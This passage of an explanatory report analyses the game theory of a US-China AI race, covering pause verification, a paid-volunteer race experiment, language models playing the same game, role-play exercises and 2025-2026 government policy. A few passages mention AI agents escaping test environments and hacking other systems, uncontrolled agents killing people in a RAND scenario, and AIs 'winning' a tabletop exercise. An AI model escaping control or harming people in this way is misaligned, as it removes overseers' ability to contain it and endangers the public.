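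In the paper's scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause lowers that to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent. These lower figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on, the chance after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

Rivals that are nearly equal have less time to catch each other cheating on a truce. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the two countries would never agree. This complicates the earlier argument that a truce makes most sense in a close contest, though near equals may still have the best reasons to agree.

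### How reliable verification must be

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average, but it would not reassure a government that fears being conquered, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about six times as many findings per month, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay in the example.

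Detection also deters only if the honest country would respond to a breach. In the example, it prefers a race, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. But if the game uses the scenario's risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race against it, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. Safety research reduces the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend heavily on the paper's illustrative payoffs.

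Being overtaken during a pause matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after the 36-month pause ends because its research is much faster.

*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In RAND's repeated game, with p = 0.9 and the earlier numbers, such inspectors must catch a breach at least 57 per cent of the time in each round. If inspectors instead caught every breach but raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of rounds, then 31 per cent of the time countries using grim trigger would start a race by accident before AGI arrived. If the rate of false alarms rose above about 7 per cent, an accidental race would be so likely that neither country would have a reason to hold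 back. A shorter punishment would make mistakes less harmful but cheating more tempting.

It is uncertain whether inspectors could meet such standards. Patell and Guest point to several technical problems that researchers must solve before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. Counting chips is probably easier than judging what a model can do, and in the window calculation a late breach is so fast because of the number of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. For example, a full list of data centres would help a rival planning sabotage as well as an inspector. The paper counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so adding this danger would shorten every agreement in its tables.

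## What experiments and simulated races have found

In the models described so far, every player chooses its best reply to the others' choices. Researchers can't rerun a race between governments to check whether governments would do the same, so they have studied paid volunteers, language models, and officials and experts who act as governments in role-playing games.

### A race between paid volunteers

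Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished the experiment. They were in their late twenties on average, and 44 per cent were South African.

Each participant ran a company in a two-player race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. They then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

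In each round, two safe companies earned 1 point each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival 0.6. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the companies split if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. A loser faced no risk of a setback, so it kept its round earnings.

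In a single round, unsafe development is dominant, and it even pays both companies more than mutual safety. Only the setback gives them a reason to hold back. To find the equilibria, Fernández Domingos and Han start with two fixed plans, always safe and always unsafe. If r is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs over a whole race are:

- both always safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each
- both always unsafe: (1 − r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − r) each
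- one unsafe, one safe: (1 − r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − r) for the unsafe company and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the safe one.

It is an equilibrium for both companies to play safe if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − r), which requires r to be about 0.515 or more. It is an equilibrium for both to play unsafe if 68(1 − r) is at least 5.4, which requires r to be about 0.921 or less. Both companies therefore race when r is below about 0.515 and hold back when it is above about 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria and the companies are in a trust game.

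The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on. The third column shows the result of applying the calculation from earlier sections to these payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria with fixed plans | Confidence in a safe rival needed to play safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Both unsafe | No level is enough | 64 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Both safe or both unsafe | 68 per cent | 56 per cent |
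| 90 per cent | Both safe or both unsafe | 3 per cent | 56 per cent |

People responded to risk much less than the theory predicts. When the risk was 10 per cent, they should always have chosen unsafe development, but more than a third of their choices were safe. When it was 90 per cent, anyone who saw even a small chance that their rival would always choose safe development should have done the same, but most choices were unsafe. A participant who chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time and won at that risk level had about an even chance of losing everything.

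Fernández Domingos and Han committed in advance to testing whether people would play more safely at a 90 per cent risk than at a 60 per cent risk, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members took significantly more risks than the others. A separate test of each person's appetite for gambling did not predict how they would play. The prediction that only mutual safety would survive above a 92.1 per cent risk remains untested, because no group faced a risk that high.

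Participants could easily respond to each other, which fixed plans do not allow. A company can be unsafe once and then copy its rival. If the rival is always safe, the company finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Constant safety is therefore no longer part of an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

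Fernández Domingos and Han add this plan and a gentler one, which starts safe and then copies. Racing is still the equilibrium at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy, so both stay safe throughout. The gentler plan also does well against a company that always races, because it stays half a step behind, loses, and so avoids the setback.

This richer theory is no better at predicting what people did. In a version where successful plans spread through a population, unsafe choices are very common at 60 per cent and almost disappear at 90 per cent. The model resembles the data only if payoffs have little influence on which plans people adopt and people often switch plans at random.

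### How much falling behind matters

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people who were behind took more risks, which is the result the paper's title refers to. They found this by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and it is weaker than the title suggests.

When both companies had been safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what the participant did in the first round. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, in which those who were ahead were more likely to make another. These data give only modest support to the idea that participants gamble to catch up when they are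 losing, though they may well do so.

There is better evidence that people copied each other. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had made one in the previous round, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. This link also weakens in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the results for copying and for falling behind both narrowly miss statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither result shows cause and effect.

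If people do copy each other, a single reckless move can start a race that neither side wanted, and restraint can spread in the same way. This is closer to the repeated games of the previous section than to a game in which both sides choose once, at the same time.

The experiment therefore tests one part of the equilibrium claim, that players switch from racing to restraint as the danger grows. It cannot show that competition causes the racing, because every participant had a rival. Participants also made each choice alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2, whereas the US or Chinese government decides through many people and agencies, over months, and could lose far more than it had won.

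### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company race, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small versions built for speed and low cost, although the researchers call all seven frontier models in their subtitle.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 per cent |
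| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 per cent |
| People | 56 per cent |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73 to 83 per cent |

The models also varied much less from race to race than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of moves. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5 races fell into two, both starting with mutual safety.

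GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move and was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Of the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in what best predicted its choices, and it acted unsafely less than half as often as they did.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory. It was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its overall average of 33 per cent suggests that it was rarely unsafe at 60 per cent too. Two players limited to the two fixed plans would behave this way if they always settled on the equilibrium with the highest payoff for both. But a model playing a copy of itself has an easier task than a government, because players that reason identically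 rarely end up with one safe and the other unsafe, which is the outcome that makes restraint dangerous. The US cannot assume that China will reason the same way and reach the same conclusion.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. A model that cannot calculate expected payoffs may still reach an equilibrium, but not by working out its best reply.

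Small changes in wording also mattered. Presenting the same game through different stories moved Qwen's share of unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a described personality, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher could get almost any result from some of these models by changing the description of the country they represent, so they are poor evidence of what a state would do. They are still useful for finding flaws in an experiment before paying people to take part.

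### Races with more than two players

Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to become harder as more countries join a race. Pham and colleagues simulated races among three, four and five companies, but only with the two GPT models.

| Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16 per cent | 27 per cent | 22 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84 per cent | 87 per cent | 84 per cent |

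Neither model became steadily more unsafe as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe only 54 per cent of the time with one rival, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player race, and they do not claim that group size had an effect.

Adding companies also lowered the payoff from safety. In each round, the companies share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each safe company gives up 1 point. Two safe companies therefore earn 1 point each, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. If all five are unsafe, they still earn 0.8 each. A fair test of adding a third player, such as the EU, would have to keep the payoff from safety the same.

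These races also show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. Without a personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With the most risk-seeking personalities, it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Unsafe development moves a company forward faster, so Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because the companies in front were often those already taking more risks. This also makes the effect of falling behind hard to measure in the human data.

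### Role-play with officials and experts

Role-play games have more realistic players but much less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

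The game's developers published their conclusions in 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that the companies generally ended up racing each other, and that they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

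In the games where a government attacked, the threat of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on had failed to deter the leading country. These games more closely resemble the mutual sabotage in Root's model, except that the attacks came from the country that was behind.

The developers describe patterns they saw across many sessions but did not measure a rate of cooperation, so their findings cannot show how often mutual restraint would hold. The moderator also has a lot of influence. In Paris, the moderator decided that an export ban made war more likely, and a moderator with a different view of China could have steered the same players towards a different ending. The game therefore shows what people do when they accept its designers' view of the payoffs.

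Cooperation was decisive in one of two runs of a tabletop exercise from AI Futures. In that run, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and humans kept control easily. In the other run, China's government was the worried and competent one, while the companies, Europe and the other players behaved as people expected them to. The AIs won easily, partly because China had much less leverage than the US.

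This fits the earlier calculation, in which one frightened country was not enough to make restraint an equilibrium. The game also included a European player, which is rare, although Europe did not change the outcome. But there were only two runs, and in both the organisers decided in advance which government would be afraid. Much of the disagreement between the rival camps is about whether a real government would be that afraid.

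RAND has run far more exercises. Its researcher Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these, in which 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. The players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and, a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

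Before they knew who was responsible for the attack, participants discussed how they would respond to each suspect. If it was China, they would treat the attack as war and act forcefully to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so wrongly blaming China could turn a possible partner into an enemy.

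In the models' terms, the same officials were willing to play quite different games with China depending on what they believed about the danger. That supports the view that perceived payoffs matter more than fixed hostility. However, the participants were reacting to a disaster that had already happened, which is easier than giving up a lead to prevent one. There was also no Chinese team to respond to them, so these runs show only one side's reply, while an equilibrium requires a best reply from both.

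The series has since moved further from the race between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

### What a closer test would need

The most useful change to the human experiment would be to make both companies bear the damage from a setback. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas in RAND's race model, racing damages both countries. If a single draw with risk r decided whether both companies lost everything, a safe company facing an unsafe one would expect 5.4(1 − r) instead of 5.4, while two unsafe companies would still expect 68(1 − r) each. Switching to safety alone would then lower a company's expected payoff at any risk below 1, so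 mutual racing would be an equilibrium. Mutual safety would still be an equilibrium at risks of 0.515 or more.

That version would directly test Tan's argument, which predicts that people facing a reckless rival will take just as many risks at 90 per cent as at 10 per cent. If they took fewer at 90 per cent, something other than their own payoff would be influencing them, perhaps a reluctance to cause a disaster themselves, which governments might or might not share.

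An experimenter could also give some participants a random head start, which would show whether being behind causes people to be reckless. Another version could hide the rivals' moves, because participants saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas governments have to guess at most of this. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown to see whether any of them stops one unsafe choice from leading to another.

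When an American plays China in a role-play exercise, the result is weak evidence of what China would do. It does show what Americans expect of China, which is useful because those expectations affect what the US will do. The closest substitute for observing China's actual choices would be an exercise in which Chinese, American and European officials each played their own government, but none of the exercises described here is reported to have done this.

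## How the models compare with what the three governments do

Experiments can't use real governments as players, so the three governments' policies are the closest thing to direct evidence. In 2025 and 2026 the US, China and the EU each promoted AI and also tried to control it, so anyone comparing their policies with the models has to decide which ones count as racing and which as holding back.

### The United States

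In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. It made global dominance in AI a national goal, to be reached through fewer regulations, faster data centre construction and exports of American AI to allies. The plan was the administration's plainest commitment to a race, but it also included some safety work, with recommendations to test advanced models and fund research on how to understand and control them.

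Export controls fit the race models best. The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China can buy (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The department wants to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

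These controls affect the gap between the two countries, not the pace of American AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause alone but the laggard harder to persuade. The controls would therefore suit the US whether it wanted room to be careful or wanted to win quickly.

By contrast, an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to AI models. Developers can share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials decide which models qualify by testing their cyber abilities in a classified process.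 Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme to a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on returning to office.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the government could not impose it without statutory authority. Within two weeks the administration was using its export-control powers instead. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should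 Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

This is only mild restraint. A 30-day wait is about one seventh of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured, and a company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. The ban on foreign users may also have been an attempt to protect the American lead. Even so, Catalini and colleagues' prediction that rivals will cut safety to the lowest workable level looks too strong, because the US added checks during the contest.

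Trump's statements are hard to turn into a payoff. In September the president called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, but by 19 November, Bloomberg reported, the president was telling foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation". Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax puts the shared cost c at about zero, while someone who accepts guardrails only if they do not leave the US far behind China is weighing c against the racing gain g, much as in the RAND model.

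### China

China's economic planning agency said in early November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

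The essay matters for the trust game, which applies only if both governments fear a race. It weakens the suggestion that Chinese policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is probably better evidence than a speech to foreign leaders, because the journal's main readers are party officials, whom Beijing has less reason to mislead. But the essay is not itself a policy, and the promised laws may govern consumer products more than frontier research.

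China is competing as well. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026), which also reports that some Chinese commentators believe Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing the race. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. The facts in this paragraph and the last two are all consistent with NIPP's expectation that China will talk about safety in order to slow the leader. However, China would have behaved in much the same way so far if it were acting out of fear.

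### The European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due in August 2026, and the new dates ran to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Meanwhile the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. (The 7 per cent fines mentioned earlier apply to banned uses of AI.)

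The Commission's first targets under the Act may be American companies. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

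The EU delayed the rules that burden many European companies while enforcing the rules that burden a few mostly American ones. This is roughly what Papyshev and Chan would expect from a regulator seeking digital sovereignty. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards that companies needed, and both explanations could be true.

The forecast by Lancieri and colleagues fits the record less well. They expected the US to loosen its rules while the EU was strict, but the two moved closer together in 2026, when the US began vetting models while the EU was giving companies more time. This is probably because both were worried about the same model, Anthropic's Mythos. PPC Land reports that Mythos had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since April, and that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to it the day before Trump signed the June order. Lancieri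 and colleagues did say that a shared fear of AI could change their forecast, though they had in mind something closer to a global consensus.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, the first under this administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

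When Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The summit left technology competition, among other questions, unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

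The American and Chinese accounts differ even on the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's version of the same commitments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not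 mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The dispute over chips continued, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. The military pledge restricts only how AI is used, and each government gives up little if neither wanted to hand a major attack over to a machine. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The incident channel may be more useful. In the strike game from the section on sabotage, a country may strike because it fears the other will strike first, and a prompt explanation of an accident could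 reduce that fear.

### Why the record fits several games

Even if the two countries are racing despite these modest steps, that doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the RAND examples, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is 10 and a trust game when it is 25. In both, a country gains 16 by racing if its rival races. Two governments in the worse equilibrium of a trust game therefore race, just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

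The two governments may also be racing because both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call "deadlock". They may have this preference if Kreps is right that speed makes the world safer, or if their leaders believe it. Neither government would then want a treaty.

Seeing countries race is only weak evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust game. An analyst might start out thinking the two games equally likely. Countries certainly race in a prisoner's dilemma, but mistrust might also make them race 80 per cent of the time in a trust game. Seeing a race would then raise the analyst's probability for the prisoner's dilemma only from 50 to 56 per cent. A second year of racing would add even less, because racing is also an equilibrium of the trust game and countries already in it will probably stay there.

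The evidence of cooperation is no more decisive. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the September dialogue, so the summer's accidents with AI agents can't explain that decision, even though in a trust game greater shared harm lowers the confidence each side needs in the other before it cooperates. Alarm about Mythos came early enough that it could have influenced them, but so did the wish for a calmer trade relationship.

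### What would tell the games apart

The games differ in how a country responds when its rival holds back. If the country races, it gains 6 when the shared cost is 10 and loses 9 when the shared cost is 25. Observing one country slow down in a way the other could see and believe would help show which game fits better. The table shows what each game predicts when the countries choose once.

| | Does it stop if its rival visibly stops? | Does it want a pact with penalties that prevent cheating? | Does it keep a pact that has monitoring but no penalties? |
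|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | No | No | No |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | No | Yes | No |
| **Trust game** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it expects its rival to |

The American restrictions of June 2026 were not such a test, because they delayed the release of a few models by a few weeks, and Beijing had no reason to think that American development had stopped. China's small orders of H200 chips don't count as restraint either if China is building replacements.

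Spending on monitoring might be an earlier sign that governments are in a trust game rather than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game with a cost of 25, a country that thinks its rival equally likely to race or restrain will race and expect a payoff of 43 (the average of 51 and 35). If it could learn the rival's choice first and match it, it would expect 47.5 (the average of 60 and 35), so the information is worth 4.5. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the information is worth nothing, because the country races whatever it learns. But governments have other reasons to spy on each other's AI, including theft and sabotage. A stronger sign would be a government letting foreign inspectors into its own data centres in return for access to the other side's. The autumn summits produced a dialogue and a hotline but no inspections.

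Even a lasting pact would leave some doubt about whether the countries were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. As the section on repeated choices showed, countries in a prisoner's dilemma can hold back for years because each fears a later race. Their behaviour would distinguish the two games only near the end, when one side could win before the other responded. For a government deciding whether to negotiate now, it matters more whether the rival is in deadlock, and a serious offer with enforceable penalties could reveal that fairly soon.

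### Governments that do not act as one

All these tests assume that the US and China each have one set of payoffs, but the chip rule shows that US policymakers have different priorities. Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said "I understand both sides of it". The House had already passed a bill to control remote access to chips, and senators wanted powers to review export licences.

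The federal government is also fighting the states over AI regulation. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws, after an earlier draft met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. This approach hardly counts as a strategy in the game-theoretic sense.

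A defender of the models can answer that foreign rivals have to deal with the outcome of these internal disputes, whoever wins. If the president makes the final decision on chip exports, it may be enough to predict what the president will do. The payoffs can include domestic politics, such as the votes a leader would lose by signing a treaty. This reply is fair for a single decision but weaker for a promise that must survive a change of government.

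In the RAND example with a shared cost of 25, China should hold back only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that the US will. If China is 90 per cent sure that the present administration would keep a pact, but sees only a two-thirds chance that the next one would, it is 60 per cent sure that American restraint will last, so it races. Trump's revocation of Biden's testing requirement gives Beijing some reason for such doubts. But the division of power in Washington can also make a promise stronger, because a pact that Congress had written into law would be harder for the next president to abandon.

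### Narratives that change the payoffs

The models take payoffs as given. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that American, Chinese and European policies diverge partly because of national narratives, shared stories about a people's identity and the government's role in technology. These stories shape how each government understands the benefits and harms of AI. If so, an analyst can't work out the payoffs from chips, laboratories and accident risks alone.

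Talk of a race could then help to cause one by raising the value that governments place on winning. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 20 and a gain from racing, g, of 16, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If speeches about dominance persuade both governments that coming first is worth 130 instead of 100, while the technology stays the same, g rises to 0.2 × 110, or 22. That exceeds the shared cost, so racing becomes the dominant strategy.

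Modellers could respond by choosing their payoffs more carefully, since the mathematics works for any values. But if the race itself reinforces the countries' narratives, the payoffs change while the countries play, and an equilibrium calculated from last year's values may no longer be one. It is also easy to use a narrative to explain a policy after the fact. To improve a forecast, someone would have to measure a government's beliefs before it acted, and Yang and colleagues offer a way of interpreting policy more than a way of measuring beliefs. They advise policymakers to understand one another's narratives if possible, and otherwise to look for narrow technical areas where all sides need the same thing.

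### Countries outside the two-power frame

Vashistha (2026) objects in the *TIME* article *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Modellers could answer that they are describing power, not approving of it, and that only two countries are near the frontier. That answer is adequate if the question is who might build superintelligence first, but not if the question is whether the outcome is good for everyone else.

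Other countries also affect what the two powers can do. The November chip rule requires new licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Whether Washington can deny China chips depends partly on customs officers in Singapore and data centre owners in Malaysia, but a two-player model treats denial as Washington's choice alone. China's 28 partnerships could matter in a similar way if they gave its companies customers or computing power abroad, though the agreements may have little effect.

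### Safety cooperation without slowing down

The US and China have begun to cooperate on safety while they compete, an option that the choice between racing and restraining leaves out. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du defend this approach in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They accept that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma over speed. But they argue that the US can benefit from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains, even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down. China has the same interest.

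Their argument fits easily into the RAND example. Both countries are racing with a shared cost of 10, so each gets 50. Suppose each can also report dangerous incidents to the other, which lowers the reporting country's payoff by 1 and reduces the damage to each country by 3. A country that reports alone gets 52, and if both report, each gets 55. Reporting is dominant, meaning each country does better by reporting whatever the other does, so it requires neither trust nor a pause in the race.

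If the burden of reporting is 4 instead, a country that reports alone gets 49, while each would get 52 if both reported. Safety cooperation then becomes its own prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and Du recognise this problem, since a laboratory that discloses a failure bears the burden and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. The model therefore predicts cooperation on measures that leave the country taking them better off, such as a hotline, and much less on measures that expose secrets. So far, this prediction fits the Trump-Xi agreements better than either "race" or "restrain" does.

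Easy forms of cooperation, such as joint safety work, may have a drawback, because making a race safer also makes racing more tempting. With a shared cost of 20 and g at 16, the countries are in a trust game. If joint safety work cut the cost of racing to 14, two racers would each get 46 instead of 40, but racing would become dominant, so mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. The extra 6 benefits governments that are racing anyway and have no prospect of a pact, but governments close to a pact could lose the 60 that each would get from mutual restraint.
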